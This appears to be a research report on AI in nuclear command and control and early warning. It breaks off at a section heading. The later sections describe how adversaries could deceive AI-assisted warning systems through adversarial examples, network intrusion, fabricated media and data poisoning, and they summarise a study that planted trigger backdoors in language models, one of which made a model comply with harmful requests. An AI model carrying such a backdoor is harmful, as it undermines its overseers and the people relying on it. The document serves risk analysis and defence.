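# Spoofing and Cyber Vulnerability as Arguments for Human Control of Nuclear Command

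## How does a warning of nuclear attack reach the person who can order a launch?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, support its leader's decision and carry an authenticated order to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Militaries are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to early warning, the part of NC3 that detects and assesses missile launches, and to the software that advises commanders. This has heightened an old worry that an adversary might set off a nuclear exchange by feeding these systems false data or breaking into them. That danger is one reason people give for keeping humans in charge of nuclear use. Whether it is a good reason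 depends partly on what the people in NC3 do and how many minutes they have to do it.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers must refuse an illegal one. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, borrows the political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between scenarios in which the president wakes up the military and those in which the military wakes up the president. When a president calls the Pentagon unprompted, no missiles are incoming, so the staff can ask questions and summon advisers. A false warning is dangerous when the military calls the president, because the time to decide is already running out.

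### From the satellite to the missile crew

US Space Force infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust almost as soon as the engine ignites. Ground stations process the signal and send it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders what they see and how confident they are that it is an attack. In a fictional scene based on open sources, *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives an operator less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert.

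If confidence in the warning is high enough, an emergency conference begins. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it works from the bottom up, with increasingly senior people joining until someone asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge at the Pentagon would probably skip most of this and bring in the president immediately through the White House Military Office, on a secure line. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

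The United States has five large early-warning radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. They could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, while people are still discussing the warning. This second detection matters because a rule called dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, to agree before anyone treats a warning as confirmed. Sunlight on high cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it would not show up on radar as a missile.

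Accounts differ on how strictly the rule of dual phenomenology applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle writes that the president could hear of an attack within minutes of launch and could order a strike before the radars had provided any data. Her account seems closer to the law, since the rule constrains the people who give the warning, and the president's authority doesn't depend on any sensor.

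The head of Strategic Command would then brief the president on the strike options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". A former aide compared the simplified list to a breakfast menu. The president may pick an option, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait. Blair estimates that the briefing might last as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, with six minutes or less for the president to decide.

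To give an order, the president reads a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that release the weapons. The centre can send this within a minute, according to Knight-Boyle, or a couple of minutes, according to Blair. Missile crews check the message against a sealed card in their safe. Five crews of two officers watch over each squadron of 50 silo missiles. Only two crews need to turn their keys, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Silo missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about 15 minutes, or 12 by Brown and Lewis's estimate in *Reframing the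 Nuclear De-alerting Debate*.

### How many minutes

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that. According to Falcone and colleagues, planners concluded that an effective counterstrike needs a launch sequence of at least five minutes. That leaves about 25 minutes for everything else if the missile comes from Russian territory, or about ten if it comes from a submarine near the coast.

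| Step | Intercontinental missile (about 30 minutes' flight) | Missile from a nearby submarine (about 15 minutes' flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Almost at once |
| Warning crew assesses and reports | Under 2 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Radar picks up the missile | About 10 minutes after launch | Depends on the launch point |
| President confers and decides | Under 10 minutes on most estimates | Whatever the other steps leave of the first 10 minutes |
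| Command centre authenticates and sends the order | 1 to 2 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Silo missiles leave | About 2 minutes after the order arrives | About 2 minutes after the order arrives |

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. The Congressional Research Service and Knight-Boyle both report less than ten minutes. Brown and Lewis repeat an estimate of at most twelve, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives two or three at best. Most of these figures are calculated by taking the missile's flight time and subtracting time for detection, assessment and launch. Analysts subtract different amounts, so it would be a mistake to rely on any single figure. But none of the estimates would leave an hour to trace an odd signal back to its source.

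The deadline exists because of launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. American officials usually call it "launch under attack". The United States adopted the posture in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its silo missiles and command posts before it could reply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that no rule requires a president to fire when warning arrives, and that under the Biden administration's 2022 policy, presidents need not rely on doing so.

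Critics argue that having the option to launch before warheads land puts pressure on a president to use it. Blair says the military calls this "jamming" the president, and quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that the whole process pushed presidents towards launching before the first warhead landed. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, defenders of the option reply that a president can always choose to wait, that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that nobody today would read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack.

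The defenders are right that waiting is possible. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles survive as well. By waiting, a president risks losing some of the silo missiles and perhaps the means of giving orders at all. That would be a serious loss, but it would not eliminate all ability to retaliate. The reply about ambiguous data is weaker because it depends on a false warning looking ambiguous, and someone forging one would try to make it look clear.

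The always/never dilemma, a phrase Brown and Lewis take from Feaver and Peter Stein, underlies the argument over launch on warning. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident, without authority or through a mistake. Saltini and colleagues sort measures into positive controls, which ensure that an authorised launch happens, and negative controls, which prevent any other kind. Electronic locks and the two-person rule are negative controls. Launch on warning is a positive control, and the voting arrangement among missile crews is in effect one too. The two kinds of control often conflict. A state that shortens its reaction time to make an authorised launch more certain gives up some of the checking that helps prevent any other launch.

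### Four jobs for people

People do four jobs along this chain. Operators interpret sensor data, such as a flare on an infrared sensor. Warning crews and their commanders confirm a warning or decline to. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Command-centre staff and missile crews carry out any order to launch.

In its narrow sense, human control requires that people make the decision on nuclear use. Broader versions also require people to carry out the steps that inform the decision and put it into effect. A state could fully meet the narrow requirement while software did all the interpreting and confirming. Its president would then choose freely, but based on information that no person had checked.

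Much of the software is decision support, which summarises, ranks or recommends but does not itself give orders. Such software is not new. Saltini and colleagues list programs that combine sensor feeds into a threat assessment, track the readiness of forces, lay out options with their consequences, and compose the launch message once a person has decided. Whether a person still contributes much alongside such a program depends a good deal on what the screen shows. The sergeant in the scene by Falcone and colleagues used to check each alert against the raw sensor data. After an upgrade he can no longer see that data, so his confirmation only passes on the program's assessment.

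The person who can order a launch is also likely to believe the warning. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence unclear. Long periods without an attack may strengthen this bias. A warning system correctly reports "no attack" day after day, and its operators come to trust it, though this record is almost no evidence of how it would perform in a crisis.

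### Other countries

States rely on early warning to different degrees, depending mainly on how much of their force an enemy could destroy on the ground. Blair (2007) described the Russian and American command systems as geared to launching en masse before enemy missiles arrive. According to Brown and Lewis, Soviet leaders feared a strike on the leadership even more than the Americans did. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its weapons between submarines and aircraft. Neither has missiles in silos, and a submarine on patrol can wait, so neither country needs to launch on warning. For decades China kept a small force that it meant to use only after absorbing an attack, but it is now building the means to react sooner.

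China is building what the Pentagon calls early warning counterstrike. It "probably made progress" towards this in 2024, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. The Heritage Foundation, drawing on Pentagon findings, writes that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, very likely for this purpose. It adds that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

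China's government denies that its nuclear policy has changed. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson restated the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep only the minimum that security requires (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026). Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, also finds continuity, arguing from Chinese sources that the size and shape of the force have always followed leaders' judgements about who the main adversary is. Neither point rules out launch on warning, because a state that fires on a true warning can say it has kept a no-first-use pledge. If the warning is false, however, that state has struck first without meaning to.

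So it matters how China would check a warning, but the evidence is thin. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology rule, although it now has the satellites and radars to support one. Chinese military researchers write mostly about merging data from many sensors into a single rapid verdict, often with machine learning. Merging the data suppresses noise from any one sensor, but it can also hide whether two independent sensors agreed. Richter and Tom say they cannot be very confident, because they are inferring secret procedures from published technical papers.

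Advance notice of a test launch helps crews on the other side interpret it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says that Russia remains committed to exchanging such notices with the United States, and that China reportedly gave Washington little warning before testing a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026.

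## Where is AI used in nuclear warning and command today?

Most of the public evidence about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comes from the United States, and much of it concerns software that turns satellite data into missile warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a discussion of AI in NC3 among 30 specialists and officials in Washington in February 2025. According to this summary, the United States was already using rule-based AI (programs that follow rules written by people) in its nuclear forces, for example to merge data from several command centres for early warning. It was probably also exploring machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. It was unclear whether the United States was considering generative models such as ChatGPT, which produce new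 text or images.

### In service

In September 2025, the US Space Force accepted new software for processing data from its infrared warning satellites. A warning squadron in Colorado operates the software, which is part of a programme called FORGE. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning machine learning at every layer of the software. The company says this makes the system much more sensitive, so crews can detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

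SciTec was promoting its own product, and it did not explain which tasks the machine learning performs. Space Systems Command, which buys such equipment for the Space Force, confirmed that the software was in operation and credited it with faster detection and longer tracking, but did not mention AI. So machine learning is very probably part of the American warning system now, but it is much harder to tell how far any particular warning depends on it.

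The participants at the Washington workshop thought that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI. Judging by FORGE, the satellite ground stations are being updated faster than the rest. SciTec can now send improvements to the working system continuously, and in October 2025 it expected to make four more major deliveries within two years. Frequent updates help crews keep up with new missiles, but each update may change how the software behaves, so the Space Force has to keep testing it.

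### In development

The best-documented project is a Northrop Grumman program for discarding false missile tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has joined as one moving object. Personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official Space Force article from about 2023. That works out to about five real events a month. These false alarms are spurious tracks on an operator's screen, not warnings that reach the president.

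The program uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, operators would see about 1,300 tracks a month instead of 6,500, though there would still be about 240 false tracks for every real one.

The program lost no real events in the trial, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks. If they were as rare as in daily operations, there were only about 80, and a filter that discards 1% of real launches would have a more than 40% chance of losing none of them. The developers may well have included a larger share of real launches, which would make the result more convincing.

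Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the program rejects. Sodders describes operators being shown fewer false events, which suggests that the software hides them. But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the program would label a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters because operators cannot correct the wrongful rejection of a real launch if they never see it. Stengel added that the developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. Until they do, the program has to classify an unfamiliar missile by its resemblance to older ones.

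The project's current status is uncertain. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would start operating in 2025 at the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of American warning satellites. Neither Northrop nor the Space Force appears to have announced that it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still describes only the development work of 2024. The project may have been delayed, become part of FORGE, or entered service without publicity.

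Even less is public about AI in NC3 cybersecurity. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) lists it as an area of continuing work but identifies no programme. Officers on a panel in March 2025 gave some idea of what the military wants, as reported in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to find trends in cybersecurity data that would show what adversaries were doing. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for an order from the president to the forces. He said signals would be going in a hundred directions and a human operator could not tell which channels an enemy had compromised.

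Neuman also argued that a human must stay in the loop to make sure that the data are not corrupted, because AI is only as good as the data it receives. This is hard to reconcile with his point about message routes. If operators cannot tell which channel an enemy has compromised, it is not obvious how they would recognise corrupted data coming through it without a separate source to check against.

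### Proposed

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies to propose software that would combine information about space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for a system that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The system should tell apart objects that are close together, attribute events to particular countries or weapons, and produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two.

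The unit wants the software to attach a confidence score to each alert, explain its reasoning and record where the data came from. It also wants three ways of using the alerts. An analyst could take part in each step, a person could supervise and step in when necessary, or the software could feed an automated process by passing its results directly to other machines in command-and-control systems.

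The request does not mention nuclear forces. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places it in the context of missile defence, where crews must quickly decide which incoming objects to target with scarce interceptors. A two-second response makes sense for that job but would add little to a president's decision, where the assessment and the conference take up most of the time. But commanders could use the same picture of incoming missiles for both purposes. Shanahan argues that a review of AI in nuclear decisions should therefore include conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence systems, and this project is a good example of what he means.

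Some proposals are much further from the launch decision. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported that the Air Force was seeking a single AI interface for its Minuteman III missile maintenance records, which are now spread across about 60 systems. A mistake by that interface might send a technician to the wrong part, but there would usually be time to notice.

### What Strategic Command has said

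General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a defence intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (*AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). His command was already developing what he called "human-led" decision support tools. He also asked for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and the indirect ways AI might enter nuclear decisions.

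Trevithick quotes an example Cotton gave the following month. If a president asked for something that needed new planning, Cotton would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. AI could also help his staff process intelligence and track the state of their forces. He said the command would never have a WOPR, the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

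The use Cotton described is decision support, and the president would still choose among the options. But the specialists at the Washington workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI. They thought AI was most dangerous where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to check the output. Drafting nuclear options in two minutes would meet all three conditions. Staff now spend two hours on a plan, and presumably use some of that time to find mistakes in it.

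By March 2026, Cotton's successor was using stronger language. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes the new commander as saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander said they enabled USSTRATCOM to analyse and interpret "vast data streams", and linked them to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. Kimball fears that the speed AI makes possible will weaken human oversight of the main decisions and the plans behind them.

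In June 2026, however, Scharre and Depp wrote that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating its AI work on intelligence analysis, conventional planning and operations, and office work, and had used AI to support analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

These accounts can be reconciled. Scharre and Depp are comparing the Pentagon's priorities, while the commander was describing the daily work of one headquarters. Strategic Command's staff could rely heavily on AI to sort intelligence even if the Pentagon had no large programme for nuclear AI. The commander did not name any system or task, so we can infer little about the warning system itself from the word "integral". AI can also enter warning systems without being a high priority. FORGE brought machine learning into missile warning through an ordinary upgrade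 of ground software, and the background paper for the Washington workshop expected AI to blend into NC3 in much the same way, as computing in general came to depend on it.

That makes the lack of rules more worrying. The workshop's participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with a non-AI solution.

### Other nuclear-armed states

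The evidence on China is mostly inference. The workshop included a session on China with two academic experts, who had little public information to work with. Participants thought that the Chinese military was moving towards "intelligent warfare", with linked systems under an increasingly centralised command. They found Chinese opinion divided about the risks, and thought that Xi Jinping might not share the military's enthusiasm. The Chinese papers that Richter and Tom studied don't show that any machine learning is in service.

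China has reason to want faster warning because its mobile missile launchers depend on staying hidden, and American AI could search images for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear AI.

Russia, Britain and France publish much less than the United States about the software in their nuclear systems, so they may have AI programmes that are not well known. Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is killed, is decades old and is little guide to current machine learning, although it often comes up in discussions of Russian AI. An ally of the United States could receive a warning that American AI had helped to produce without having bought any AI itself. The unit that operates the U.S. warning satellites and radars serves international partners as well as the United States,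 according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*.

Secrecy may itself be dangerous. Participants at the workshop worried that states would assume the worst and wrongly believe that a rival had connected its early warning to an automatic launch system.

### Why militaries want AI in these systems

AI is used in nuclear warning mainly because of the amount of data. Better sensors pick up more missiles, but as Stengel pointed out, they also produce more false tracks. Adding satellites increases the load further. Operators who spend less time dismissing false tracks have more time for the few that might be real.

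AI could also help operators check a warning. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. Other software could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and alert operators that the equipment might be faulty. Detecting faults seems one of the better uses of AI, since technical failures have caused several false nuclear alarms, and operators who suspect a sensor can check other sources. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

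These checks are most convincing as protection against noise and broken equipment. A filter that removes tracks that don't look like missiles won't remove a false track that an adversary has designed to look like a missile.

Earlier detection would probably give a president little extra time to respond to a large missile launched from a known field, because satellites already detect its exhaust almost at once. The benefit should be greater for fainter launches and for weapons that are hard to track after their engines burn out. AI also offers a less dramatic gain in maintenance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists maintenance and operational planning as areas where AI can make the nuclear enterprise more efficient.

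Cotton's larger hope was that AI would give leaders more "decision space", meaning more time to think before they act. Faster analysis could do that if leaders used the minutes it saved to think. Some participants at the Washington workshop expected AI to leave leaders less time, because quick answers from a machine may encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also noted that a government can gain time in other ways, such as by changing its doctrine. A president who did not plan to launch before the first warhead landed would gain more time than any of this software could provide.

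## How could an adversary deceive an AI-assisted warning system?

Spoofing means feeding a sensor, network or model false signals so that it reports something that is not there, or misses something that is. A missile warning passes from a sensor through processing software to an operator's screen, and then to commanders who weigh it against other information. An adversary could interfere at any of these points, or earlier, while engineers are still training the software. The open literature describes five main routes. Two of them, adversarial examples and data poisoning, work only against software that learns from data. The other three, false sensor signals, network intrusion and fabricated evidence, are older than machine learning, but AI changes how hard they are to carry out.

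| Route | What the attacker needs | What the operator would see | Effect of adding AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signals at the sensor | A way to produce heat or radar echoes where the sensor is pointing | A detection that the raw data support | Crude fakes get harder, faint ones may get easier |
| Intrusion into the network or display | Access to the computers or links between sensor and screen | A normal screen with false contents | More software to break into, but better tools for catching intruders |
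| Adversarial examples | Knowledge of the model, and control of something the sensor observes | A confident label that may not fit the raw data | Possible only with machine learning |
| Data poisoning | Access to the training data, perhaps years ahead | Nothing unusual until a planted pattern appears | Possible only with machine learning |
| Fabricated media | An internet connection, or a way into intelligence reporting | Reports that make an attack seem likely | Much easier |

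### False signals at the sensor

An attacker can deceive an infrared warning satellite directly, without breaking into any system, by producing heat that resembles a missile's exhaust. But the source must be very bright, appear somewhere a missile might plausibly come from, and climb and accelerate as a rocket does. The surest way to meet all these conditions is to launch a rocket, which few attackers could do without revealing where it came from. A radar detects echoes of its own signal, which a transmitter can imitate, but the false track must remain physically plausible for several minutes.

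An operator who rechecked the raw data would not discover the deception, because the sensor did detect something. A different kind of sensor might expose it.

Machine learning could make such fakes harder or easier to pass off as real. Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks compares dozens of features of each track, and a forger would have to get most of them right. But SciTec advertises its new ground software as more sensitive, and a system that picks up fainter missiles may also pick up fainter imitations. Much depends on the alert threshold the designers set, because a lower one catches more real launches but also lets in more false ones.

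Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the software that merges sensor data must separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms caused by hackers, without discarding signals that independent sensors confirm. A designer can easily make the software better at one of these tasks but worse at the other.

### Intrusion into the network or the display

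An attacker inside the computers between the sensor and the screen can forge the display without having to imitate a rocket. The operator would see an ordinary display that shows an attack that isn't happening or hides a real one. Something similar happened by accident in 1979, when a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on live screens at NORAD. An operator can detect a forged display by checking the raw data, but only if they can get the data by a separate path. In the fictional scene by Falcone and colleagues, the sergeant had lost that path in an upgrade.

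An adversary could target either the equipment or the people who work with it. Hays notes that the US military is only now replacing many analogue parts of its nuclear command system with digital ones, which gives hackers new openings. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, points out that hackers can obtain and study the commercial hardware and software that military contractors use. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, suggest that a submarine with no outside connections at sea may be vulnerable when it docks for maintenance. Specialists interviewed for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* worried about AI-enabled attacks on the staff responsible for nuclear security.

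A forged display would deceive an operator whether or not the program behind it used machine learning. The Atlantic Council similarly says that the weaknesses of military AI in general are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences are different once forces depend on it. AI does bring more software, data links and frequent updates, each of which is a possible entry point. Frequent updates help defenders fix flaws quickly, but they also give an attacker a reason to tamper with an update before it arrives.

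AI can also help the defence. Johnson and Krabill describe tools that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it, but they warn that these tools themselves give an attacker more places to interfere.

### Why missile warning is hard for machine learning

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, but no one has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Engineers must instead train it on test launches, space launches, conventional missiles fired in wars, and simulations. Tamburrini argues that this scarcity of data may reduce a system's accuracy. He adds that even if synthetic data filled the gap, a system with good average accuracy could still make a serious mistake.

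Each substitute differs from a real attack. States usually test missiles one or a few at a time, from known sites, and often with notice. A large attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors. Engineers can simulate all of that, but only as they imagine it, so a model's success at recognising simulated attacks doesn't show that it would recognise a real one.

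A warning system's service record gives only limited evidence of its reliability. Suppose a system runs for a year without a false warning of attack. If false warnings arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a clean year is e<sup>−λ</sup>, or about 5% when λ is 3. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean year is consistent with a true rate of up to three false warnings a year. Thirty clean years would lower that limit only to one every ten years, and software that changes several times a year never builds up such a record. The calculation also assumes that future data will resemble past data, but an adversary would choose inputs that were new to the system.

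It is also hard to find out what a model has learned. Tamburrini explains that a person recognises a cat by its whiskers and ears, while a neural network may rely on scattered groups of pixels that mean nothing to people. A warning model might similarly depend on an incidental feature of its training data, such as one common to test ranges. Its developers may not discover this until the model encounters data without that feature.

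Software that advised leaders on fighting a nuclear war would have an even worse problem because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out, there are no training data for that task.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The model turns its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a score for each possible label. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the score for a wrong label.

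An attacker can shift a model's score with changes that are individually too small to notice, because their effects add up. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, the score can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With thousands of pixels, this shift can be large.

Tamburrini recounts well-known cases in which researchers caused image classifiers to label a school bus as an ostrich and a model turtle as a rifle. In 2021, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan showed that the method also worked on a physical object. They used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to change the light falling on a stop sign in a way that people could hardly see, and an AI system then classified it as a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

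Anyone looking at that sign would still have seen a stop sign. Johnson and Krabill draw the same contrast in an invented scenario, in which an attacker causes a weapon system to classify an airliner as a military target. The trick would be unlikely to fool a human eye, but the supervisors don't notice it in time. In missile warning, an operator has less to go on when the label is wrong, because a distant launch appears to an infrared satellite as a small bright source, not a recognisable picture of a missile.

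In other respects, a warning system is a harder target than a road sign. The researchers with the projector had the sign in front of them and could see the results. Someone attacking a warning system would have to change how a distant object appears to a satellite, probably without a copy of the model and without finding out whether the change had worked. Small changes also add up less in a model that uses dozens of features than in one that uses thousands of pixels. Many of those features can't be changed independently because physics links them. For example, an object cannot change its speed without affecting its later altitude.

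This method seems better suited to hiding a real missile than to faking one. An attacker who launches a missile controls it, and might adjust its flight so that the software classifies the track as false. To fake an attack, the attacker would need another object that the software would mistake for a missile, and many such objects to suggest a large strike.

Defences remain weak. In June 2026, AI Frontiers said that making AI resist manipulated inputs had historically proved very hard. Tamburrini says there is no patch, because the weakness comes from how deep learning works, not from a coding error. Hays recommends having teams attack the system before it enters service. They would find some weaknesses but could never show that they had found them all.

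### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, long before a crisis, so that the model later errs in a way the attacker wants. Johnson and Krabill report that a workshop found that manipulating data during training could make a whole system unreliable, while manipulating a live input affects only one situation.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much bad data an attacker would need to poison a large language model (LLM), which learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. That would make the largest models the safest, since even 0.1% of their text is an enormous amount.

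The team tried to plant a backdoor that would let a model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then make it produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen word fragments.

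The 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models, with 13 billion parameters, were not protected by training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The team measured the attack's success by how much less predictable the models' text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant noticeable damage, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

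Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in another it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Each time, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but only slowly.

These results apply only partly to missile warning, mainly because attackers have less access to the training data. Anyone can publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it, but the military's records of missile tracks are not public. An attacker would probably have to break into a contractor or a military archive. Hays adds that poisoned or manipulated data could come from allies. A rival state can also affect the records without hacking, because American sensors record its missile tests, though it cannot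 choose how American engineers label them.

Only about five of the 6,500 tracks that operators follow each month are real launches. If an attacker added 250 forged "real launches" to the training data, that would be more than four years' worth, and the engineers would probably notice. But 250 forged "false tracks" would be less than 4% of a single month's total. On these figures, it would be easier to train the software to dismiss a certain kind of missile than to raise a false alarm. Forged launches would be harder to spot if the training data also included simulated launches, which engineers can generate by the thousand.

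The figure of 250 comes from language models, and a track classifier might need far fewer or far more. Two other lessons carry over better. Even a tiny share of bad data cannot be assumed harmless, and ordinary testing may miss a backdoor because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

Language models used near the warning system are closer to what Souly and colleagues tested. The Pentagon has given its employees AI tools through a platform called GenAI.mil since December 2025, and Strategic Command has been developing AI to help its staff process intelligence. A poisoned model could leave a report out of a summary whenever a certain phrase appeared. There is some uncertainty even about these models, since today's leading ones are much larger than any the team trained.

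### Fabricated media and false context

Commanders judge a warning both by sensor data and by whether an attack makes sense at that moment. An adversary can try to influence the second judgement with forged videos, recordings, documents or news reports, which may require only an internet connection. The warning crew's screen would show nothing unusual, but the officers and advisers interpreting it would have been reading false reports that war was close.

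An attacker could make an otherwise unconvincing alert convincing without tampering with the warning system, by first forging reports that make an attack seem more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite alert is 10,000 times more likely during an attack than at other times. On a quiet day, an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a million, and the alert should raise that to about 1%. If forged reports had already persuaded the officer that the chance was one in a thousand, the same alert should raise it to about 91%.

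Johnson and Krabill imagine one state's hackers releasing a fake video of a second state's commanders planning to strike a third. The hackers get the video to the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system, and the third state escalates. The scenario is hypothetical, but AI Frontiers reports that fabricated media has misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. These cases don't show that a forgery has affected a nuclear warning. Leaders have much better sources than social media, and intelligence staff can check a video against intercepted messages or satellite pictures.

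Convincing forgeries used to take skill and money, and AI makes them easier to produce. It could also help them reach commanders more directly. If a forged video and a false radar track both entered the threat software that the Defense Innovation Unit has proposed, the software might count them as two separate pieces of evidence for the same event. This risk makes the unit's requirement to record where data came from especially important.

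An adversary can also combine these routes. Hays's fictional nuclear crisis begins with months of hacking, attempts to poison AI training data and efforts to manipulate public opinion. Satellites then pick up ambiguous heat signatures. By then, each doubtful signal would seem to confirm the others.

### AI-assisted hacking and the cryptography findings

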